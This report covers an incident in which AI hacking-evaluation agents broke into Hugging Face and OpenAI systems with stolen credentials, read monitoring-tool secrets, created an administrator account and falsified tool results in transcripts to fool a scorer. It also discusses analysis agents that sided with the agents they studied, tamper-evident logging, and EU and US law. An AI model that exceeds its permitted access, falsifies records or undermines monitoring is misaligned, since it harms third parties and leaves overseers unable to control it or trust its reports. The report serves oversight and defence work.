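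The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and expects that other errors remain.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first agent might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

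Claude Code's auto mode hides an agent's explanations from the model judging the agent. The investigators couldn't do the same, because the explanations were much of what they needed to study. They could have asked one model to judge the actions alone and another to read the reasoning, then looked at the cases where the two models disagreed.

GPT-5.6 Sol may also have had a conflict of interest, because it was reviewing the conduct of the agents in the attack and had powered about 5% of them. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but is not confident that it would have detected them. A model that favoured agents like itself could have protected them simply by leaving damaging transcripts off its lists.

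Using a model from another developer would reduce this risk, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to let a competitor's model read its transcripts. An easier check is to add transcripts with known falsifications and count how many the analysis agents find. The investigators got one such result by accident when the sweep missed the message board founder's falsification. A deliberate test with 50 known cases would have let them estimate how many real ones the sweep had missed.

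The AI analysis had faults, but it found things that the investigators would almost certainly have missed, such as the 96 transcripts. When an analysis agent flags a suspicious entry, a person can read the entry and judge it. The agent's errors are much harder to catch when it reports finding nothing, as with METR's conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people.

### 19 July: inside OpenAI's own systems

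The agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July, but some continued to attack OpenAI's research systems. METR did not examine this phase and had no transcripts from it. This account comes from OpenAI (2026), which says that CrowdStrike, a security company, helped it validate what the models had done.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of accounts |
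| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors |
| 19 July, 16:48 | An agent created an administrator account |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Staff deleted the administrator account |

The monitoring tool raised the alert before the agents read the secrets, but the agents kept running for more than five and a half hours after the alert and read the secrets in that time.

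OpenAI does not report that agents used the sensor credentials, and it does not explain what the credentials allowed. Depending on their permissions, such credentials might let an intruder read the data a monitoring tool collects, send the tool false data or switch off part of it. The agents could reach the credentials because OpenAI kept them in the same store as other secrets for its research systems. The monitoring tool was therefore partly in the same trust domain as the systems it monitored.

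Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and reported that its own investigation had found the same account and the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

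The two companies made the connection by comparing records a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI's transcripts already showed agents openly discussing the attack in their reasoning as they carried it out, but the company's automated monitors, which check models' reasoning for signs of trouble, did not cover these evaluations.

### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had seen earlier signs of the problem. In late May, one team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, the security monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run could continue.

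On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made the package server unavailable. Staff investigating the failure found that someone had taken administrator control of the server. They rebuilt it and fixed the flaw that the agents had used, and OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Agents had built a new board by the following day.

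The oversight channels had delivered some of the relevant information well before the attack on Hugging Face, but to different teams at different times. Nobody with the authority to stop the evaluations combined it, and better logs alone would not have solved this problem.

### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI removed the package server from this part of its research systems, moved risky work into stronger sandboxes and added several independent limits on network access. It is also installing more sensors on individual machines. It isolated the research model behind most of the attack and stopped all work with it.

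OpenAI now requires monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). For OpenAI's newer Astra models, the rule covers all tool use. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

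If that last rule had applied to the alert of 19 July, staff should have paused the agents by about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the secrets. In practice it might have taken longer, because staff might not have known what to pause. The alert concerned account use, and they only later linked it to ExploitGym. OpenAI is building tools to find and stop evaluations across the company, which should help.

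OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and improving its monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how they would handle something new. A page also doesn't stop an agent unless staff act on it. Staff had received an alert on 27 June, found the cause and let the run continue, so the duty to pause is at least as important as the monitors.

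### How much a transcript can prove

A transcript is weak evidence if the agent can influence what goes into it. These agents falsified results within about a day of setting up their message board, although OpenAI had tried to confine them and they had misunderstood how it would score them. An agent with a real secret to hide would have a stronger motive to do so. METR found that no agent altered existing entries, but this finding covers only the period up to 13 July, before the agents gained much wider access to OpenAI's systems. METR says it cannot rule out that they succeeded later.

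The investigators still reconstructed most of what happened. They identified the writer of nearly every message they sampled, followed projects that involved hundreds of agents, and worked out why agents had joined the attack. They even found the false entries by reading the transcripts that contained them.

Both points hold because a transcript contains several kinds of record, and the agents tampered with only some of them. They falsified the results of tool calls but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, and a sweep for agents planning to disguise theirs found none. The message archive and Hugging Face's records also provided evidence from outside the transcripts.

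| Record | What it added | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and results | The order of each agent's actions | False in places in at least 96 transcripts |
| Written reasoning | Agents' stated motives, and remarks that a fake had worked | Need not match the real cause of an action |
| Message archive | Who shared what with whom, and a test for missing transcripts | Agents had administrator access before OpenAI copied it |
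| Hugging Face's records | Independent evidence of the attack | Agents had broken into some of the systems that produced them |

Many companies keep only tool calls and results, to save space or protect privacy. A company that did so here would have had only the part of the record that the agents falsified, without the part that exposed them.

The agents' reasoning may not always be this candid. METR is not sure why they acted as if no scorer would read it. One reason may be that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their reasoning, so they have had little reason to learn to disguise it. If a developer starts rewarding or punishing what its models write in their reasoning, even with good intentions, investigators could lose their best way of detecting a falsified transcript.

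## Logs that reveal tampering

METR thought OpenAI's agents were unlikely to have altered the message archive before OpenAI copied it, but could not rule it out. A tamper-evident log, which makes later changes detectable, can settle this kind of question if someone saved a small piece of data about the log beforehand, where the intruder could not reach it.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns a record of any length into a value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte digest. The same record always gives the same digest, and almost any change to the record gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same SHA-256 digest.

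In a hash chain, each entry's digest covers both the entry and the digest before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its digest, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agents' runs, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

Suppose an agent places three orders, for $40, $75 and $20. A toy hash function multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the new amount and keeps the last two digits, starting from a digest of 0. Someone later changes the second order from $75 to $15.

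| Order | Original amount | Original digest | Amount after the change | Correct digest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | 40 | $40 | 40 |
| 2 | $75 | 55 | $15 | 95 |
| 3 | $20 | 05 | $20 | 85 |

The log still lists 55 as the second order's digest, but anyone who recomputes it gets 95. If the forger replaces 55 with 95, the third entry fails the check, because its digest should now be 85 and the log has 05. The forger therefore has to recompute every digest from the change onwards. With this toy function, the forger could instead pick a false amount that keeps the old digest, such as $175, but a real hash function prevents that.

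### Why someone else must hold the latest digest

A forger can quickly recompute the last two digests and replace them with 95 and 85, and the log will then pass every check. But an auditor who had written down the original final digest, 05, would notice that the log now ends in 85. She would not need a copy of the orders.

She should also write down the number of entries, because if someone deletes the third order, the first two still form a correct chain ending in 55. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening genetic designs made with AI agents, explains that without a recorded count, a shortened log looks the same as one that was always short. In BioFirewall's current release, one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it. The chain can reveal accidental damage and tampering by ordinary users, but the administrator could rewrite the chain undetected.

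The auditor's digest protects only the entries made before she saved it. If she saves one every hour, an intruder can rewrite up to an hour of entries.

Who should hold the evidence that a log is unaltered depends on who might dispute the log. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) conclude in *Agent Flight Recorder* that a company checking its own records can use a hash chain and write-once storage. Two companies that trust the same outsider can send digests to a timestamping service or a shared public log. They built their own system around a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, but they recommend a blockchain only when the parties have not agreed on anyone to trust.

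### Keys that cannot rewrite the past

A machine may be able to send out its latest digest only once a day. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a way to protect the entries it writes in between:

1. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere begin with the same secret key, A_0.
2. The logging machine adds entry j to its hash chain and seals the new digest with the current key, A_j. The seal is a code that only someone with the key can compute.
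3. The logging machine replaces the key with its hash, A_{j+1} = H(A_j), and destroys the old key.

An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 and can compute all the later ones. But nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards, so the intruder cannot recover the key for entry 200 and cannot change that entry and reseal it. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can compute every key and check every seal.

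The intruder controls everything the machine writes from entry 501 onwards and can also delete old entries, though the trusted machine will notice the gap. Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier version of the paper, that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent one. Preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot erase data, such as a write-once disc. They mention that Cliff Stoll attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

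They also suggest that machines record one another's latest digests in their own logs. An intruder who wanted to rewrite one machine's log would then have to alter the other machines' logs too.

### Hash trees

A hash chain is slow to check because the log's owner has to supply data about every later entry to prove that one entry belongs to it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that such a proof might take 800 MB for a log of 80 million events. They reduced the proof to 3 KB by arranging the hashes in a tree.

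Take a log of four entries whose hashes are A, B, C and D. The log's software hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results:

AB = H(A ‖ B)

CD = H(C ‖ D)

root = H(AB ‖ CD)

The root depends on every entry, so it serves the same purpose as the last digest in a chain. Suppose an auditor has the root and the third entry, and wants proof that the entry is in the log. The owner sends her D and AB. She hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD. If the result matches her root, the entry is in the log.

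This proof needed two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a hash chain of the same length, the proof for a randomly chosen entry would average about 17 MB.

The tree can also prove that entries have only been added to a log, with none changed or removed. Suppose four more entries arrive, with hashes E to H. The new root is the hash of the old root joined to EFGH, the combined hash of the new entries. An auditor who kept the old root needs only EFGH to check this. If someone had changed the second entry, hashing her old root with EFGH would not produce the new root. The proof is longer when the old log's size is not a power of two, but for a log of about a million entries it never needs more than 21 hashes.

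These proofs are the basis of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. A company can watch the logs for certificates that someone has obtained for its website without permission. *Right to History* (2026) reports that Certificate Transparency protects billions of certificates, and proposes similar logs for AI agents' actions.

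A dishonest log owner could still keep two trees and show them to different people, and each tree would pass every check. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling acknowledge this weakness in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the system's specification, and say that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Crosby and Wallach propose that everyone who receives a root pass it on to auditors, who compare the roots and demand proof that they belong to one growing log. If nobody does this, the owner can tamper with the log without being caught.

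### What a valid log can still get wrong

A log can be false when it is first written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and then made aider's software record false information. In 14 runs the log left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it included a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed its check all 28 times. A hash chain would probably also have passed for the 7% of transcripts in which METR found falsified tool calls, because the agents faked the results before they were logged.

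Missing entries cause the same problem, as with the files missing from Copilot's log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no check of the agent's own log can solve it. If an agent sends two emails with permission and a third without, and leaves the third out of its log, that log is identical to the log of an agent that sent only the first two. The signatures, hash chain and outside digests are valid in both cases.

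Disproving a claim about an agent is easier than supporting it. If a company says that a person approves every outgoing email, one email without an approval disproves the claim, provided the approval records are complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs a record that captures every email, including any the agent didn't report.

Hashing also doesn't keep log entries secret. Anyone with access to the log can read them unless the company encrypts them. Crosby and Wallach leave encryption to other tools, while Schneier and Kelsey's design encrypts each entry under its own key, so an auditor can receive the keys to only some entries.

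### Collecting records outside the agent's reach

The remedy for false and missing entries is a second record that the agent's software does not write. Dai and colleagues examined 16 toolkits and products for running agents and found that none kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the agent's software. Three kept a log designed to be append-only, but the agent's software wrote it. The other 13 kept no such log.

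Logs can be incomplete even when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejects a reply if the model asks for several tool calls at once. It then saves a log that contains neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent had left tool calls out of the logs for 19 of 28 runs, for this or a similar reason, and nothing in those logs looked wrong.

Their own system uses one program to log every message between an agent's software and the model, and another to log every program the agent starts and every file it changes. The researchers then compare this outside record with the agent's own log. An event that appears only in the outside record may have been left out of the agent's log, and one that appears only in the agent's log may be fabricated.

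They tested the comparison on logs in which they had removed, changed or added one item, using rules they had fixed before the runs. It found 64 of the 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, but found real gaps in 15 of them, all from tool calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

In an earlier test, AI models and people looked for similar alterations by reading the agent's log alone. The best model flagged 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the clean ones. The comparison does much better because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that a well-written entry is false.

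Both recording points are necessary. In another experiment, the researchers changed failing test results to passing ones before they reached the model or the agent's log, so the record of model traffic contained the same false results. But the other program had logged each test's exit code, which showed that the test had failed. This exposed the tampering in all 11 runs that had a failing result to change.

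The outside record doesn't include the text of a run's final tool result, because nothing sends that text back to the model. Dai and colleagues also tested only 14 short tasks, and they assume that the company running the system is honest. To check that assumption, they retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their record exactly. Few companies would think to ask for those copies, but they are a useful outside check because the company running the system cannot edit them.

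The machine that runs the agent should be able to add entries to the outside log but not read, change or delete them, so that an intruder on that machine cannot erase old entries or learn what they contain. Dai and colleagues gave their two recording programs separate database accounts and blocked every network route out of the agent's environment except the one they were logging.

Numbering log entries helps too. If the log store receives entries 41 and 43 but not 42, it can detect that 42 was lost or removed. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that decides, on a separate machine, which tools an agent may use. The system numbers each decision, and its checker reports gaps in the numbers separately from altered entries. Numbering does not reveal actions that the software never recorded.

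In a fictional case from Zhao, an agent's signed log lists three outgoing emails and verifies correctly, but the company's mail server shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth email by another route, the log may have lost an entry, or an employee may have used the agent's account. Zhao leaves the question undecided and says that a record of which program connected to the mail server would settle it. Zhao also recommends that companies choose a second source of records for every important kind of action and compare the two routinely.

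### Three systems built for agents

Three research systems from 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents. They protect against different attackers.

| System | What it records | Assumed attacker | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues | Tool calls, approvals and results | Someone who takes over the agent's machine | About 48 microseconds (millionths of a second) and 512 bytes per event |
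| Logging layer by Shah and Kathrotia | Actions, and text entering or leaving the agent's memory | Someone who controls what the agent reads, but not the logging software | 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the event, and 524 bytes on average |
| Outside record by Dai and colleagues | Model traffic, programs started and files changed | The agent's own software | Storage of 2.78 times the size of the logs it checks |

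This overhead is small. An extra 48 microseconds per tool call adds up to about a twentieth of a second over a thousand calls. Dai and colleagues' system uses a lot of storage mainly because two of the agents rewrite their whole log at every step and the researchers kept every version. The record needs only about 1.08 times as much space as the logs.

Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, hash trees and a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested each layer by tampering with an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. The chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions. It missed only those to the last entry, which has no later entry to check it against. Adding the trees made these detectable too. Only the full system, which puts the trees' roots on the blockchain, detected someone keeping two versions of the log. These results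 follow from the mathematics, so they mainly show that the software works as designed.

The system publishes a root after every 100 events. If an agent produces one event per second, an intruder could rewrite at most about 100 seconds of history. At this interval, publishing roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Publishing a root every ten events instead would cost about $23 on the cheaper network and reduce the exposure to ten seconds.

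Bindschaedler and colleagues do not try to guarantee that every action reaches the recorder. They suggest making the recorder harder to bypass by running it on hardware that can prove to outsiders which software it is running, but they have not built this.

Shah and Kathrotia's system would help a company investigate its own agents. It would do little for a customer who distrusts the company, because it isn't designed to protect against an operator who can rewrite the log store. Agent Flight Recorder suits that customer better, though she would still depend on the company to record everything and give her the entries.

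All three are research prototypes, and none of the papers reports a company using its system. Commercial software has begun to add simpler protection. Dai and colleagues cite Dapr, a toolkit for building distributed applications, which in June 2026 added a feature, off by default, for detecting tampering with its workflow histories.

Technical standards may encourage wider use of tamper-evident logs. Zhao cites a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that would require tamper-evident audit records for agents. But the draft's minimum fields don't include details such as an email's recipient. A log could meet the requirement and prove that an agent sent an email, but not show who received it.

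### Deleting personal data from a permanent log

A customer may ask a company to delete her data, or the company may have promised to delete it after a year. If her data is inside a hash chain, removing it breaks the chain, and an auditor can't tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

The usual way to allow deletion is to keep the content out of the hash chain. When an insurer's AI agent emails a customer, the permanent log could contain the entry number, the time, the tool and a digest of the message. The message itself would be stored separately and encrypted. If the customer asks for deletion, the insurer destroys the message or the key that decrypts it. The log can still be verified because the digest has not changed.

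In aiAuthZ, a clean-up program erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps the entries themselves. It also records the erasure in the chain, so an auditor can see that it was deliberate and when it happened. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes recording agents' activity on a blockchain, similarly advises keeping sensitive records off the shared ledger, where nobody could delete them.

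Agent Flight Recorder encrypts every event with its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. But the software calculates those keys from a single key for the whole batch. Destroying one event's key doesn't erase the event, because the company can calculate the key again. To erase one customer's message, the company has to re-encrypt any other messages in the batch that it wants to keep, then destroy the batch key. A separate random key for each customer would make erasure simpler.

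A digest can also reveal short or predictable content. If the log contains the digest of a ten-digit phone number, someone could hash all ten billion possibilities on an ordinary computer and find the match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed hashes for identifiers in the log. These mix a secret key into the calculation, so nobody without the key can test guesses.

Even then, the log may show that a particular customer contacted the insurer at 14:02 on a certain day. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies European data protection law depends on the country, whether someone can link the remaining details to a person, and how long the company keeps them. They describe their method as a practical tool and do not claim it is legally sufficient.

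Deletion also removes evidence. Suppose the insurer deletes messages after 90 days, but customers have a year to complain. If a customer complains in the tenth month, the insurer can use the log to prove that the agent emailed her, but not what the email said. If she kept the email, the insurer can hash her copy and compare it with the digest, as long as it still has any key it used for the hash. Otherwise, neither side can prove what the agent wrote.

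## What the law requires of logs and oversight tools

An insurer can largely choose how long to keep its AI agent's messages, such as 90 days. From December 2027, EU law will require the insurer to keep logs for at least six months if it uses AI for certain purposes, such as setting the price of someone's health insurance.

This rule is part of the EU's AI Act, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those for medical devices, and AI that performs a safety function in a product covered by those laws can also be high-risk. An agent that emails suppliers or writes code would normally fall outside both lists, so the duties would not apply to most of the agents in the cases above.

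### Five duties for high-risk systems

The Act calls the company that develops a system its provider and the company that uses it a deployer. *Article 12*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and major changes, and monitor the system in use. Article 12 specifies what the records must contain only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out for themselves which events are relevant.

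The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system safely. Providers must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires resilience against outsiders who try to exploit vulnerabilities to change a system's "use, outputs or performance".

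Providers must keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Other laws, especially on personal data, can override the six-month minimum. *Article 26* also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to immediately report any serious incident they identify to the provider and the authorities.

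Six months of logs would have been enough to investigate METR's three-week theft, but not to investigate the gap in Copilot's log if that gap lasted more than a year. Both retention duties cover only logs under the company's control, so a customer may have no logs to keep if its vendor holds the only copy.

### Later dates, and an exemption for older systems

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The amendments did not change the wording of the five articles.

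Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit is sold before the deadline, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore sell identical copies in 2029 without meeting the logging duty. Software rarely stays identical for two years, so the exemption will often depend on which updates count as significant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

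### Tamper-evident logs and accurate prompts

None of the five articles expressly requires a tamper-evident log. A provider could record events in an ordinary database that its administrator can edit and still satisfy the wording of Article 12. A regulator might argue that such a log doesn't give the "level of traceability" the article requires, at least for a system whose decisions people are likely to dispute. Article 15 is a weaker basis for this objection, because a log is arguably not part of a system's use, outputs or performance.

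Article 14 more plausibly requires accurate approval prompts, although it doesn't mention them. A person can't effectively oversee a system if the prompt names the wrong file, as happened in Wiz's GhostApproval tests. A high-risk system with that flaw would probably breach the article. But the coding assistants Wiz tested are not normally high-risk, so Article 14 would not have helped their users even after 2027.

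The legal support for effect binding is less clear. A person's power to override an action does little good if the agent can change the action after she approves it. But a provider could reply that she can still press the stop button.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. Anthropic's study of approval fatigue supports this concern, since warning testers about the bias would not have reduced the number of prompts they had to answer.

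It is also unclear whether logs must show how people exercised oversight. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because they don't capture the source of many serious failures: confusion over who was responsible or how someone carried out a check. This is persuasive as engineering advice but less so as a reading of the law. Article 12 explicitly requires a record of who verified a result for remote biometric identification, which suggests lawmakers did not mean to require it everywhere.

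### What the draft standards add

Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into specifications. The standards are voluntary, but a company that meets a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement.

Four drafts matter for oversight tools:

- CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), from the European standards bodies, covers logging, including storage and retention.
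- CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European version of an international standard, defines common logging capabilities and a model for organising the information.
- CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) covers the cybersecurity of AI systems.
- prEN 18229-3, which DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists in a September edition, covers human oversight.

VDE, a German engineering association, says in its summary that systems need a clear logging strategy and should log events during human oversight as well as normal operation. This would fill part of the gap in Article 12. If EU rules ever require hash chains or signed approvals, the requirement will probably come from standards like these, because the articles are too general.

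Smith (2026) pointed out in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither logging standard was final in June 2026. CEN-CENELEC listed 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the international standard, less than six months before the first duties apply. Providers who wait for the final text will have little time to rebuild their logs.

### Monitoring software under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, whether or not they involve AI. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same,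 and the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notice. Manufacturers must also inform affected users.

This covers many makers of monitoring software, including any company that sells a gateway, a trace viewer or a recording library for customers to install in the EU. Purely hosted services are generally outside the Act, but a manufacturer's own cloud service counts as part of its product if the product needs that service to perform one of its functions. An observability platform that receives traces from the vendor's installed library might be covered for that reason. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is mostly exempt, although organisations that support such projects have some reporting duties.

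The malicious LiteLLM release of 21 October 2026 came six weeks after the reporting duty began. The Act counts an incident as severe if it introduces malicious code into a product or its users' systems, as this release did. If LiteLLM counts as a manufacturer supplying the EU market, its early warning would have been due on 22 October. LiteLLM's paid enterprise edition makes it easier to argue that the company acts commercially, but the release affected the free version.

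By contrast, LangSmith's four flaws would not have triggered the duty even if it had been in force, because there was no reliable evidence that attackers had exploited them. Makers may report such flaws voluntarily.

From 11 December 2027, products will also need secure default settings, like those Arize introduced for Phoenix. The products will have to protect stored data from changes the user has not authorised and report if the data is corrupted. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring tamper-evident logs. But the user of monitoring software is usually the company that runs the agents, so the rule would not stop that company from rewriting its own records.

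The European Union confirmed in its July 2026 amendments that a high-risk AI system meeting the relevant requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

### State laws in the United States

The three main state laws apply to developers of the most capable models, not to makers of monitoring tools. The details below about New York's law come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those about Illinois's law come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

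| Law | In force from | Main duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Report critical safety incidents to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents to the state | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit | Every year from 2028 |

New York's duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, California's duty applies to any frontier developer, and the deadline for notifying law enforcement of an imminent threat is 24 hours.

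SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a catastrophe that a model helped cause. The fourth, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine that developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must take place "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The Legislature's analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

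This clause is unusual because a developer may have to report deception before it has hurt anyone. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a falsified log would not count as one unless it led to such harm.

The public will learn little from California's reports. People cannot obtain them through public records requests, and legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed, according to CalMatters (2025). The state can also send reports to the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security, according to the text on Counsel Stack.

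The Illinois audits could let outsiders check a developer's account against its records, but how much they reveal will depend on what the auditors can see. In its investigation at OpenAI, METR initially received transcripts containing only about 30% of the relevant activity. An auditor with a fixed list of documents might never discover such a gap.

### Braintrust's breach

What follows is analysis of how these laws might apply to three events, not a ruling by a court or regulator.

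In May 2026, an intruder gained access to a Braintrust cloud account that held customers' API keys. The legal duty most likely to apply is breach notification under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. If the intruder could also read personal data of people in the EU, for example in stored traces, Braintrust would have had to tell the affected customers without undue delay. Those customers would normally have had 72 hours to notify a regulator, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. A company's API key is not usually personal data, so the theft of keys alone would probably not trigger this duty.

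SB 53 would not apply to the Braintrust breach, because Braintrust is not a frontier developer and a key that lets someone use a model does not give them its weights. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began four months after the breach, so it did not apply either. If the breach had happened after September, it would be unclear whether the duty applied, because the affected service may not have been part of a product that customers install.

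The AI Act would not have applied directly either, even after 2027, because an evaluation platform is not in itself a high-risk system. But Article 25 will require providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with companies whose tools or services they use or integrate in those systems. The July amendments made violations of this duty punishable by fines. A gateway that carries every request is clearly part of such a system. It is less clear whether a platform used only for testing counts as part of the system, or whether the agreement must cover security breaches. Customers would still be wise to ask for a clause requiring notice of such breaches.

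### METR's transcript viewer

Probably none of these AI or product-security laws required anyone to report the bug in METR's viewer, even though it could have exposed unpublished evaluations of several developers' models. METR is not a frontier developer, and the bug put transcripts at risk, not model weights. The viewer is a public website, not a high-risk AI system or a product METR sells. METR also found no sign that an attacker had exploited the bug.

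Data protection law could apply if the exposed transcripts contained personal data. Otherwise, any duty to tell the developers would presumably come from METR's contracts with them. The public learned about the bug because METR chose to publish an account of it.

### The July 2026 transcripts

OpenAI is a frontier developer in California, and SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. Only the deception clause in the law's definition of a critical safety incident plausibly fits this case, since nobody has reported a death, an injury or a billion dollars in damage.

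It is unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI. METR found that they were trying to fool the scorer, never a person. But the scorer was software that OpenAI ran to check its models, so it could reasonably count as part of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI could also argue that the agents tried to subvert its monitoring but failed, although METR's findings suggest otherwise.

The exception for evaluations probably would not protect OpenAI, because it covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", and OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not falsified records.

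The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. The falsifications METR saw were crude trials that posed little threat to 50 lives on their own. But many agents in the same group had broken into another company, and SB 53 includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight among the ways a catastrophe could happen. A regulator could therefore find that the whole episode met the condition, even if the false entries alone might not.

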